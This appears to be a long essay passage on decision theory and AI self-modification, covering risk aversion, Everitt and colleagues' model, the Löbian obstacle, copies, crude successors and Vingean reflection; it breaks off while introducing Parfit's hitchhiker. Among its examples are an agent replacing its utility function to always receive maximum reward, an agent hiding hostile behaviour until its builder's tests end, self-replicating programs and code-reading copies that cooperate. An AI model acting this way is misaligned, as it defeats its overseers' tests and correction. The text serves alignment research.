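An agent may also want a successor because it judges risks one act at a time. Suppose a casino has two buttons, one that does nothing and one that gives a 60 per cent chance of winning $1 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $1. A single press of the second button has a mean gain of $0.20 and a standard deviation of about $0.98. If the agent scores each act by its mean gain minus half its standard deviation, a simple form of risk aversion, pressing that button scores 0.20 − 0.49 = −0.29. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent refuses the bet every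 time.

A third button builds a successor that will take the bet 100 times. If the bets are independent, the mean gain is 100 times larger, at $20, but the standard deviation is only ten times larger, at about $9.80. Building the successor scores 20 − 4.90 = 15.10, so the agent builds it, even though the agent always refuses the bet itself. The successor has less than a 2 per cent chance of losing money overall.

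The agent self-modifies under the replacement test, even though the casino's payouts don't depend on how anyone thinks. The no-gain proof doesn't apply because the agent isn't maximising expected utility. Its score for a hundred bets isn't the sum of its scores for the separate bets, so it can choose what looks best each time and still end up with a sequence of choices it considers poor.

Risk aversion alone doesn't cause this. Suppose an agent does maximise expected utility, but each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last, and it would refuse the single bet however much money it had. Whatever the first 99 bets left it with, the hundredth would lower its expected utility. The same is true of the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. So this agent also refuses the package of a hundred bets, and doesn't want the successor.

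If the first agent applied its score to its whole future instead of to each act, it would rate a hundred presses at 15.10. It might then not need a successor, provided it could stick to the plan. But with five bets left, the remaining bets score 1 − 1.10 = −0.10, so it would want to stop. If it foresees this, then with six bets left it is considering a single bet, which it refuses. The same reasoning applies to every earlier bet, so the agent never plays. It needs either a successor or some way of choosing a policy once and following it to the end.

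### Naming the next policy

The no-gain proof covers a single choice. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can change themselves at every step. In the usual model, an agent acts, receives an observation and acts again. In theirs, each action has two parts:

a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1})

The part ǎ_t acts on the world, and π_{t+1} names the policy that will choose the next action. That policy then selects the one after it. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. In a second version of the model, the agent names its next utility function, u_{t+1}, and its next policy is optimal for that function. This hardly restricts the agent, since every policy is optimal for some utility function.

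Some of the model's classifications are surprising. A program that learns from experience doesn't modify itself, even if its behavior changes greatly, because its policy already specifies what it will do after each possible experience. But a Mars rover that damages its computer by hitting a rock does modify itself, because the damage changes its future policy.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for such an agent to value an action. All three discount utility by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step into the future. In the table, E is the expected value, u_t is the current utility function, and V is the value of what follows under the policy shown.

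| Value function | Value of an action | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_{t+1} + γV(current policy)] | Encourages it |
| Ignorant | E[u_t + γV(current policy)] | Makes no difference |
| Realistic | E[u_t + γV(named policy)] | Discourages harmful changes |

A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. Ignorant and realistic agents both judge it by their current utility function, but an ignorant agent predicts its later actions as if it couldn't change, while a realistic agent predicts that its later actions will follow the policy it chooses now.

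In their main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To use invented figures, suppose γ is 0.9, ordinary play earns an average of 0.5 a move, and the agent would play carelessly after the change and average 0.1. Counting from the next move, playing on as before is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. A hedonistic agent values the change at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum, and makes it. An ignorant agent expects to play as well as ever, so it values both options at 5 and might make the change by accident. A realistic agent foresees the careless moves and values the change at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so it leaves its utility function alone.

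Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For the realistic agent, they show that if its initial policy is optimal, then at every later step its latest policy chooses an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one its initial policy would have chosen. They prove this one step at a time. If the agent switched to a policy that would act worse after some possible observation, its expected utility would be lower than if it had kept its initial policy, so an optimal agent wouldn't make that switch.

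Under this theorem, a realistic agent may still replace its whole program if the new one acts equally well, and the new program may act badly in situations that the agent will never reach. But the theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's earlier result, from 2012, established only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Even the ignorant agent has such a policy, but it could just as well choose a policy that ruins it.

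The guarantee also depends on perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount, ε. After t steps, the future value it stands to lose can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 1 at step 45 and reaches 10, all the agent could have had, at step 67. The loss grows because of discounting. At the first step, the agent counts a loss at step 45 at only about a hundredth of its size, so if it tolerates an error of 0.01, it may name a policy that will lose 1 by step 45.

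These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly. They also find that the possible loss doesn't grow if the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best according to its own beliefs and utility function, so it has no reason to change itself in ways it would consider worse.

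A stricter rule would be to make only those changes that the agent can prove are improvements. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines a version that requires proof that a change immediately increases utility. The paper warns that a change that passes this test may still violate the conditions the agent needs to learn reliably.

### What the model excludes

All five assumptions of the no-gain proof reappear in the model of Everitt and colleagues. Each new policy has the same available actions and access to the same history, and computation takes no time. An assumption they call modification independence covers the other two. The agent's utility can't depend on which policies it has named, so it can't be rewarded for the change itself. The probability of its next observation depends only on what it has done in the world and what it has observed so far.

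Modification independence excludes any Predictor that reads the agent's program. Suppose two agents have done and observed exactly the same things, but one has named a policy of taking one box and the other a policy of taking both. If the Predictor reads their programs before it fills the boxes, they will probably find different amounts of money, but modification independence requires them to have the same chance of finding the million. Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption about observations as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. That may be fair for an agent playing chess, but the assumption excludes the problems on which a CDT agent would want a different decision theory.

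They see an advantage in leaving modifications out of the utility function, because an agent that disliked all self-modification would also be discouraged from making useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes its program faster. That is a good reason, but their agent has nothing to gain from a faster program because it has unlimited time to think in their model.

The notation also classifies a successor in advance as part of the environment. When the agent in America builds another in China, it uses the part of its action that affects the world. The model records a modification only if that agent names a different policy for itself. Tětek and colleagues, who borrow the model, acknowledge that it keeps the agent separate from its world. They write that for an embedded agent, it is not formally clear what constitutes a self-modification, and it may not even be possible to define one.

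## An exact copy

Building an exact copy seems to be self-modification only in the trivial sense that "do nothing" is an algorithm, and the replacement test gives a tie. Classifying it is still complicated, because "identical" can mean several things and even the strictest copy can want something its builder doesn't.

### What "identical" means

Two agents can have the same code but behave very differently. Suppose the agent in America has spent ten years learning that a certain river in China floods two days after heavy rain in the hills. If it builds an agent with the same program but an empty memory, the new agent will ignore the rain and fail to predict the flood.

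Two agents can also have the same input-output behaviour, and so follow the same policy, even if one calculates its answers and the other looks them up in an enormous table. The difference might still matter to a builder that wanted to prove something about its successor, because a fact can be easy to prove about one program but hard to prove about another that does the same thing.

A stricter kind of copy has the builder's memories as well as its code, like a snapshot of a running program. Right after copying, the two agents would respond identically to the same future inputs, provided that any random numbers they use are also the same. They soon diverge because one is in America and the other is in China, so they receive different inputs. The copy is useful only because of this divergence. If its inputs always matched its builder's, it would always do the same thing as its builder and could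 do no work that required a different response.

This divergence need not count as a modification. Learning isn't a modification in the model Everitt and colleagues use, and two copies that learn different things can still follow the same policy. The claim about copying is therefore most likely to hold if we define an exact copy as one that starts with both its builder's code and its builder's memories.

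### Copying is not doing nothing

Suppose 100 events in China will need a response, and each one that an agent handles in time is worth 1 unit. Because of the delay, the agent can handle only 30 of them in time from America. An exact copy in China could handle 90, but building it would use up 50 units.

| Choice | Events handled | Building cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
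| Build an exact copy | 90 | 50 | 40 |

The agent should build the copy, as it should at any cost below 60 units, though a cheaper, weaker agent might be better still. It should not build a second copy, which would cost another 50 units and could handle at most the 10 remaining events. These are ordinary questions about costs and benefits, and the agent can't answer them by observing that its design stays the same.

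Making an exact copy is like doing nothing in that it doesn't change the agent's design, but it is still an action with effects. A program that copied itself onto every computer in an office would stop everyone else's work without changing its own code.

### Goals that refer to their holder

The calculation assumes that the copy wants what its builder wants. This is safe if the goal is "handle as many events as possible", which refers to the same events whichever agent has it. But the assumption isn't safe for an indexical goal, one that refers to whoever holds it. If the goal is "get as much reward as possible for me", copying the agent changes whose reward the goal refers to.

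| Goal in the code | What the builder pursues | What the copy pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Handle the events | Handling the events | Handling the events |
| Get reward for me | The builder's reward | The copy's reward |
| Get reward for robot 1 (the builder) | The builder's reward | The builder's reward |

Suppose a robot needs a battery from the next room, and the battery is worth 10 to whichever robot holds it. On its own, the robot gets the full 10. If it first makes an exact copy of itself, the two robots agree about everything except which of them should have the battery. Say that each uses effort worth 3 trying to reach it first and has an even chance of winning. Each then expects 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so making the copy lowers the original's expected value from 10 to 2.

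In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first agent has a utility function that depends on its own perceptions, as AIXI's does. The second has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent, like the line about robot 1 in the table. The third starts by caring about everyone, then stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations. Two exact copies of this third agent would begin as perfect allies, but would stop caring about each other as soon as one of them saw China and the other didn't.

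Dai says that the first and third designs are not reflectively consistent, because both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, the case where a predictor asks for $100 after a coin toss has gone against the agent. One reader replied that there doesn't seem to be a right answer to counterfactual mugging, and asked if that was the only objection. A comment in the same thread gives a better objection that needs no predictor. In its example, somebody is about to copy an egoist, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

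Suppose that before the copying, the egoist thinks it is equally likely to end up as either copy. It expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser takes the 1 unit, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives the other copy 2 units, so it wants the chooser to be generous. But once the copies exist, the chooser knows which one it is and takes the 1 unit, because it would get nothing by being generous. The egoist can foresee this, so it has reason to become some other kind of agent before it is copied.

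This counts against the claim that copying changes nothing. The egoist would rather have a modified agent make that choice than an exact copy of itself. The replacement test also no longer gives a tie. If the reward goes to whichever agent faces the problem, and the original cares only about its own reward, letting a copy face the problem is worth nothing to the original, because the copy would make the same choices but keep the reward.

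Another commenter explains how identical code can come to have different goals. A program can store a file's position on a disk as a number. That number still leads to the same file if the whole computer is moved, but if it is copied to another computer, it leads to whatever is at that position there. Similarly, an agent can be selfish without a full description of itself, as long as its goal refers to whoever is running the code. Moving the agent doesn't change whom the goal refers to, but if the agent is copied, the copy's goal refers to the copy.

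An agent with a goal like this can still build a useful successor, as long as the successor isn't an exact copy. Someone replying to Dai asks about a selfish agent that writes a more powerful AI that cares about the agent. The two would share a goal even though their code differed. To preserve its goal, the builder has to change the code, replacing "me" with a description of itself.

Dai's own suggestion is similar. He thinks an AI of the third design would turn itself into an agent with a static copy of its current values, so that later observations couldn't change them. He is less sure that people should do the same. A person might decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and wind their values back instead of freezing them. Someone who wound them back to before the first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai draws no firm conclusion about which is right.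 The case of the two copies shows only that an egoist who expects copying has a reason to do something about its values, not which of these changes it should make.

### Why an agent may be unable to trust its copy

If the goal isn't indexical, the copy wants exactly what its builder wants and reasons the same way, so one would expect the builder to trust it. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve of building very similar agents, which can then do the same. They called this tiling, because the design repeats like tiles. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they explain that the most straightforward way to formalise the idea runs into a logical difficulty, which they named the Löbian obstacle.

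Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference. Its goal, G, is that a town doesn't flood, and it performs an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b → G, meaning "if I do b, then G". The agent is considering building an exact copy of itself, which would follow the same rule and use the same system.

1. The agent may build the copy only if it can prove in T that doing so leads to G.
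2. It can't check the copy's future acts one by one, because the copy will respond to events that the builder can't foresee and will find proofs that the builder hasn't found. It has to argue from the copy's rule.
3. By that rule, whenever the copy performs an act b, there is a proof in T that b → G.
4. The builder needs to get from "T proves that b → G" to "b → G". So for each act b that the copy might perform, it must prove in T that if T proves b → G, then b → G.
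5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves b → G outright.

The builder can't complete step 4. If T supplied what the builder needs for every possible act, T would also prove that every act keeps the town dry, including opening all the sluices in a storm, and so would be useless for choosing between acts. The builder can approve the copy if it can already prove that each act open to the copy is safe, but then it doesn't need to trust the copy's reasoning.

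Löb's theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and suppose T proves □φ → φ. Take a sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, it also proves that it has proved ψ, so it proves φ. T can carry out this argument about itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Together with □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, and therefore □ψ, and φ follows. As *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains, the argument uses only three standard conditions on proof, along with sentences that can refer to themselves. It is hard to block the argument without giving up an assumption that seems harmless.

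The builder can trust a successor that reasons less well than it does. Suppose the builder uses a stronger system, T₁, which contains everything in a weaker system, T₀, plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. It can then complete step 4 for a successor that uses T₀. But the successor can't do the same for a copy of itself, so it can approve only something weaker than T₀. An agent that started with ten such layers could pass on its work ten times, losing a layer each time. Copying is therefore not the neutral case, since the builder can approve an inferior successor but not an exact copy.

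This doesn't mean copying is riskier than staying the same. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, points out that the problem also affects an agent that reasons about its own future behaviour. The mathematician Weaver similarly argues in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine about to rewrite its code has reason to check that everything it proves afterwards will be true, but it can't establish this even about the reasoning it already uses. If a proof-based agent had to justify leaving itself switched on, it would face the same five steps. It avoids them only because it can keep running without first proving that it should.

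### Ways round the obstacle

Weaver's first remedy requires less trust from the builder. It is much easier to accept a single judgement that some act is permitted than to accept in advance every such judgement a successor might make. So the builder could let the successor think but not act, and consider its conclusions as they came. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. This remedy takes away some of the successor's independence, so it doesn't help in the example of the river in China, where the copy is useful because it can act before its builder hears the news. Weaver's more ambitious solution adds a notion of assertibility to the formal system, so that agents can reason about which statements they are entitled to assert.

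Another approach changes the logic used to describe what agents know and believe. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent when they include sentences about themselves. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the obstacle while keeping much of the ordinary meaning of knowledge and belief. This matters if, as the paper contends, most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on the logics that fail. But a logic in which an agent can safely describe itself does not yet give it a rule for deciding which successors to build.

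An agent could also give up its demand for proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses a heuristic estimator, a procedure that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof and revises its estimates when it finds better ones. Suppose the estimator finds an argument that there is a good argument that some quantity is large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate even before it finds the second argument. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust in a consistent proof system, but the paper finds no sign that the theorem rules it out in an estimator. An estimator's conclusions are provisional. It might conclude that the usual axioms of set theory are probably consistent, then revise that conclusion if someone derived a contradiction from them. The paper presents this kind of self-trust as plausible but does not establish it.

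Ordinary expected utility suggests the same solution. Suppose the agent in America thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its reasoning is unsound in some way that would make a copy in China do 200 units of damage. Building the copy is then worth 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 200 = 35.2 units, which is still better than 30, so the agent can choose to build it without proof that it is safe. But the agent estimated the 2 per cent using the same reasoning whose soundness is in question, so if the reasoning is bad, the estimate may be bad too.

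*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions how much the obstacle matters but doesn't dispute the mathematics. The objection has some merit, because people trust their own future judgement without proving anything about it, and an agent might use formal logic as a tool without relying on it for every decision. That would overcome the obstacle as it stands, but it doesn't settle what should replace proof when an agent decides whether to hand over control.

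Demski is still looking for an answer. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he describes self-trust as the bottleneck in preventing harmful self-modification. On this view, proving that agents tile mostly means finding the conditions under which one agent can trust another. Some of this work concerns updateless agents. *Abram Demski*, a MATS page about the research he supervises for that mentorship programme, describes a version based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents progress by AI, and researchers try to work out when the first should trust the second. There are several ways to avoid the original obstacle, but no generally accepted account of when an agent should trust even its own copy.

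### Playing against a copy

A builder that keeps running may have to interact with its copy. Suppose the agents in America and China are exact copies and each wants power for itself. Each can send the other some spare fuel, which lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. They choose at the same time, without communicating. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent in America.

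| | China sends fuel | China keeps fuel |
|---|---|---|
| America sends fuel | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| America keeps fuel | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, keeping the fuel) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A CDT agent treats its copy as another player whose choice it can't affect. If it thinks the copy will send fuel with probability p, it expects 3p − 1 units from sending and 3p from keeping. Keeping is better by 1 unit for every value of p, so the agent keeps its fuel. The copy reasons the same way, so both end up with 0.

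A TDT agent considers both choices to be the output of one computation. Each agent gets 2 if that output is "send" and 0 if it is "keep", so the TDT agent sends the fuel. An EDT agent that is sure the copy will match its choice also sends, because sending is good evidence that fuel is on its way. If it instead thinks the copy will match its choice with probability r, it expects 3r − 1 from sending and 3(1 − r) from keeping, so it sends only if r is greater than ⅔.

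If the two copies have learned different things while apart, they may no longer run the same computation when they decide about the fuel. A TDT agent then has to work out whether the differences affect this decision. Ten years of different weather reports might not matter, but if one copy had learned to distrust the other, it might well reason differently.

The dilemma depends on the indexical goal. Sending would add 2 to the total amount of useful fuel whatever the other agent did, so if both agents cared about that total, a CDT agent would send as readily as a TDT agent. But even copies that want the same thing can fail because their choices are correlated. Suppose two exact copies wake in identical rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and the town stays dry only if they pull different ones. If their program is deterministic, they will pull the same one and fail. A CDT agent that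 thinks its copy is equally likely to pull either lever expects an even chance of success whichever it pulls, so it sees no reason to toss a coin. A TDT agent knows that any fixed choice will fail. If each copy tosses its own coin, they succeed half the time. If the rooms instead had different numbers painted on their walls, the copies could succeed every time with a policy that uses the numbers.

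Copies can also cooperate by reading each other's code. The simplest program for this cooperates only if its opponent's code matches its own exactly. Two copies of it will cooperate, but it will defect against a program that differs by a single blank line, even if the two behave identically. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a less strict program, DupocBot(k), which searches for a proof, up to length k, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

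Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Let φ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If φ has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so φ will be true. The formal system can prove this implication, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then gives a proof of φ itself that is short enough for both programs to find. Earlier work on this version of the theorem assumed that a system could check a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length was proportional to ℓ. The 2026 paper shows that a weaker condition is enough, which lets the second proof's length grow as fast as a polynomial in ℓ.

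Löb's theorem therefore helps copies cooperate, even though it stops a proof-based agent from approving its copy. DupocBot needs "if this is provable, then it is true" for only one statement, and its own rule makes that statement true once a proof exists. The agent that wants to build a successor needs the same principle for every act the successor might take, and the successor's rule does not make it safe to open the sluices in a storm.

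## A cruder approximation

An exact copy of the agent in America would handle 90 of the 100 events in China, but it would take 50 units to build. Suppose the agent could instead build a much simpler agent using only 5 units. The simpler agent would always respond in time but often wrongly, and would handle only 60 events.

| Choice | Events handled | Building cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act from America | 30 | 0 | 30 |
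| Build an exact copy | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Build the crude agent | 60 | 5 | 55 |

The agent should build the cruder successor. The copy would handle 30 more events but cost 45 units more, so it would be better only if each event were worth more than 1.5 units. Demski and Garrabrant write that successors need to be more capable than their builders to be worth making. The crude agent reasons worse than its builder in every way, so their claim is true here only if "capable" means able to get things done in China.

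On one view, building a cruder agent is an ordinary choice, not a self-modification. The builder understands the weaker agent well enough to predict what it will do, so the builder can treat everything that happens in China as a consequence of building it, just as someone who digs a ditch treats the later flow of water as a consequence of digging.

### How much the builder has to predict

The prediction can be rough. The crude agent is a better choice than the copy if it handles more than 45 events, so the builder's estimate of 60 could be 14 too high without changing the decision. Some of the failures might also do damage, but if each harmful one subtracted 2 units, the crude agent could make seven of them and still be worth more than the copy.

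The builder could even make the decision without predicting any of the agent's responses. Suppose the crude agent handles 60 of 100 realistic drills. Its true success rate is then probably between 50 and 70 per cent, which is high enough. This method assumes that the drills resemble the real events and that the agent behaves the same way in both. A crude agent is unlikely to notice that it is in a drill, but a cleverer one might, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent working against its builder has reason to wait until the tests are over.

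A builder that compares many designs should be more careful. Suppose it has ten designs that would each handle 40 events, and each of its estimates is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. At least one estimate is almost certain to be too high, so the builder will pick a design that it expects to handle 50 events. It will value this design at 45 units and prefer it to the copy, but the design is worth only 35. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone uses it as a target. The builder can correct for it by adjusting its estimates for noise, although they point out that the right adjustment is often too hard to calculate.

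### A button that destroys the builder

Now suppose the agent in America can't build anything, but has the button that destroys it and starts the crude agent in China. Starting the crude agent uses up 5 units. The agent in America can press the button or carry on from where it is.

The agent has two options, each leading to outcomes with known probabilities, so this fits the looser definition of an action-determined problem. Pressing the button is worth 55 units and carrying on is worth 30, so an ideal CDT agent presses it. The agent then no longer exists, and a cruder program makes every later decision. The result is the same as if the agent had overwritten its own code with that program, so the button seems to be a counterexample to the claim that an ideal CDT agent never modifies itself on such problems.

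The builder's destruction causes losses, but they count like any others. Suppose that 12 of the 40 events the crude agent misses could wait for an answer from America. A builder that survived could handle those 12, for a total of 67 units instead of 55. Destroying it therefore loses 12 units and leaves nobody to correct the crude agent's mistakes.

A defender of the claim can repeat the earlier reply. Either the successor is a consequence that the first agent predicted, or it is an independent agent whose decisions stop the problem from being action-determined.

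The agent should do the same thing under either description. Under the first, pressing the button causes 60 events to go well. Under the second, an agent in China makes 100 decisions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, so the expected number of right decisions is also 60. Pressing is worth 55 units in both cases.

The descriptions are also compatible. One could argue that the crude agent's acts are really the first agent's, since the first agent chose to start it and only chance otherwise affected the result. But somebody presumably built the first agent too, so by the same argument the first agent's acts were really its builder's, and it never chose anything. If the first agent can be both an agent and a consequence of someone else's choice, so can the crude agent.

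Using predictability to decide whether an act is an ordinary choice or self-modification gives strange answers. Suppose two agents in America have identical buttons connected to identical machines in China. One has read the machine's manual and knows how it will respond to every event. The other knows only that it handles about 60 events in 100. By this test, the first agent makes an ordinary choice when it presses its button and the second modifies itself, even though both press for the same reason and with the same result.

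The reply is right that a builder can know its successor's choices in more or less detail.

### From a fixed table to a near equal

The simplest successor is a table that lists 20 alarms and gives a response to each. It is hardly an agent, and it has no obvious utility function to compare with its builder's. The more capable a successor is, the more of its behavior the builder has to trust without checking.

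| Successor | What the builder can work out in advance | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A table of 20 alarms and responses | Every response | Nothing |
| A simple formula that sets the sluices from the river's height | The response to any height, and limits on all responses | Nothing |
| A planner that looks two steps ahead | The responses it has time to check | The other responses |
| A program that learns from experience | How it learns | What it will learn |
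| An agent with nine-tenths of the builder's computing power | A few responses, for almost as much work as doing the job | Nearly everything |

Even with the 20-row table, the builder doesn't know what the successor will do on Tuesday, because it doesn't know what the river will do and therefore which alarm will sound. But it knows exactly how the successor would respond to each alarm, so it doesn't need to trust the successor's judgement.

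A complete table of responses soon becomes too big for anyone to write or read. If the right response depends on the last 30 days of readings, and each day's reading can take ten values, the table would need 10³⁰ rows. The builder has to send a program that works out its responses as it goes, and usually can't check them all. If a planner takes one second over each decision and the builder can run the planner's program ten times faster, checking a million situations takes about 28 hours, and checking a billion takes more than three years.

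So the builder has to trust the successor, rather than predict its responses, when checking those responses would take more time than the builder has. This depends on the builder's speed, the number of situations and the time available. It can also change after the successor is built, for instance if the builder gets a faster computer.

How predictable a successor is doesn't depend only on how crude it is. A very short program might choose which sluice to open by carrying out an enormous calculation, and there may be no way to predict its choice except by doing the calculation. But a child can predict a supercomputer's move in a simple enough game if there is only one good move. The theory of computation also shows that no single procedure can predict what every possible program will do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies limits of this kind to systems that improve themselves.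 It argues that self-reference creates a way for them to fail that better measures of success can't remove, and that the only remedy is to restrict the computation, for example by bounding the evaluation and considering finitely many proposals. A builder that chooses among a few short tables seems to satisfy both restrictions.

The nearly equal agent is hard to place in the original sorting because it is not identical to its builder, as an exact copy is, and its builder cannot predict it in detail, as it could a primitive agent. If unpredictability turns an ordinary choice into self-modification, building an exact copy should be a clearer case than building any of the crude agents, because the copy is harder to predict.

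### Vingean reflection

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a thinking system, often one very like oneself, whose exact outputs one can't predict. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors can't write characters much cleverer than themselves.

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to make it play better than they did. They relied on knowing how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe its moves were aimed at winning and were well chosen. As a chess program improves, one can be more confident that it will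 win but less confident about its next move.

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares make the same point about self-improving agents, which have to reason abstractly about their more intelligent successors.

The builder can prove the table safe by checking 20 separate statements, such as "if alarm 7 sounds, the table closes the north sluice, and the town stays dry". For a cleverer successor, it needs a single general statement: for every observation the successor might make, and every act it might then choose, the act keeps the town dry. This statement names no particular observation or act. For an agent that acts only on proofs, a general statement of this kind leads to the Löbian obstacle.

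A reader of the Arbital entry objects that we could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. This is correct, and someone with unlimited time and paper could play chess as well as Deep Blue. So the principle is about what an agent can predict with limited time and resources. The limit matters for events in China because by the time news of one reaches the builder in America, it is too late to work through the successor's program and make a useful prediction.

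Classical Bayesian decision theory leaves this limit out. Demski and Garrabrant explain that it assumes an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, and there is one best policy, it also knows what that policy is, so it never has to trust a judgement it can't reproduce.

This weakens the case for treating crude successors as special. The original claim was about an ideal CDT agent, which has unlimited computing power. If such an agent knows a successor's program, it can predict the successor's response to any input, whether the program is a 20-row table or an exact copy of its own. So if predictability makes building a successor an ordinary choice, building any successor is an ordinary choice for an ideal agent, including a successor with a different decision theory. Crudeness matters for an agent with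 limited computing power, but the no-gain proof does not apply to that agent.

The need for trust also doesn't separate building a successor from staying the same. In an example from *Vingean reflection*, a chess player is deciding whether to think for another minute. It can't predict those thoughts, but it trusts them to be aimed at winning, so it thinks for longer. Few people would call this self-modification. An agent that overwrites itself with a 20-row table has certainly modified itself, even though it can foresee everything the table will do.

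### When the crude agent changes itself

The builder's estimate of 60 events assumes that the crude agent stays as it was built. If the agent can rewrite its own code, the builder also has to consider what it will become. Tětek and colleagues compare how much such an agent could lose from each of four imperfections.

The agent's choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, as already described. Its utility function may instead be wrong by up to ε at each step, or its probabilities may be wrong by up to ε. It may also give too little weight to the future. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent could get at most 10 units of utility, and the table gives bounds on how much of this it could lose.

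| Imperfection | Bound on the loss at step t | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.21 at step 30, 1.75 at step 50, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because ε measures a different kind of error in each. Still, the possible loss for an agent with imperfect choices starts out by far the smallest and is the largest by step 50.

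An agent that is too impatient can lose a lot of value from the start. Suppose it can have 1 unit at each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 unit at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values the first plan at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. If the correct factor was 0.99, the plans were worth 6.8 and 93.2. The agent has lost about 86 units, but being able to modify itself doesn't make this kind of loss any worse.

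Tětek and colleagues construct a series of policies, each of which specifies the next, to show that imperfect choices can be nearly as bad as their bound allows. With the figures in the table, the first 66 policies act perfectly and every later one earns nothing. Because of discounting, the later failure lowers the value at step 1 by less than 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error.

The bound also applies only to the average over what the agent might observe. Suppose the first observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a rare kind of flood, and the agent adopts a policy that would earn nothing after such a flood. The agent would lose 9 units if the flood came, but only 0.009 in expectation, so an agent with a margin of 0.01 might accept the policy. A builder that judges its crude successor by an average over drills could easily miss the same fault.

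It is less clear that self-modification is the cause. A single unchanging policy could also be to act perfectly for 66 steps and then do nothing useful, and at step 1 it too would be within 0.01 of the best. Tětek and colleagues contrast agents that can modify themselves with agents that can't. This contrast makes most sense if an agent that can't modify itself chooses afresh at every step, with an error of at most ε each time. On that reading, self-modification is dangerous because it lets the agent replace the procedure that keeps its errors small.

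Tětek and colleagues suggest studying whether an agent aware of its own limits would be more cautious about changing itself, but they note that in their model such knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would make errors of the same size when reasoning about its errors. Their model also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent, such as by restoring its first policy. As long as that policy is still within ε of the best, restoring it would lower utility by at most ε and might raise it by much more. Unlike a builder that has pressed the button, one that stays in America can keep a backup of the crude agent's original program and restore it if the agent starts to do badly.

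## A successor with a different decision theory: what a causal agent would build

A CDT agent sometimes has good reason to build a successor that isn't a CDT agent. The clearest example is Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a man stranded in the desert values his life at $1,000,000, and a driver wants him to promise to pay $1,000 on arrival in town. Nobody can enforce the promise, and the man doesn't care about keeping promises for their own sake.

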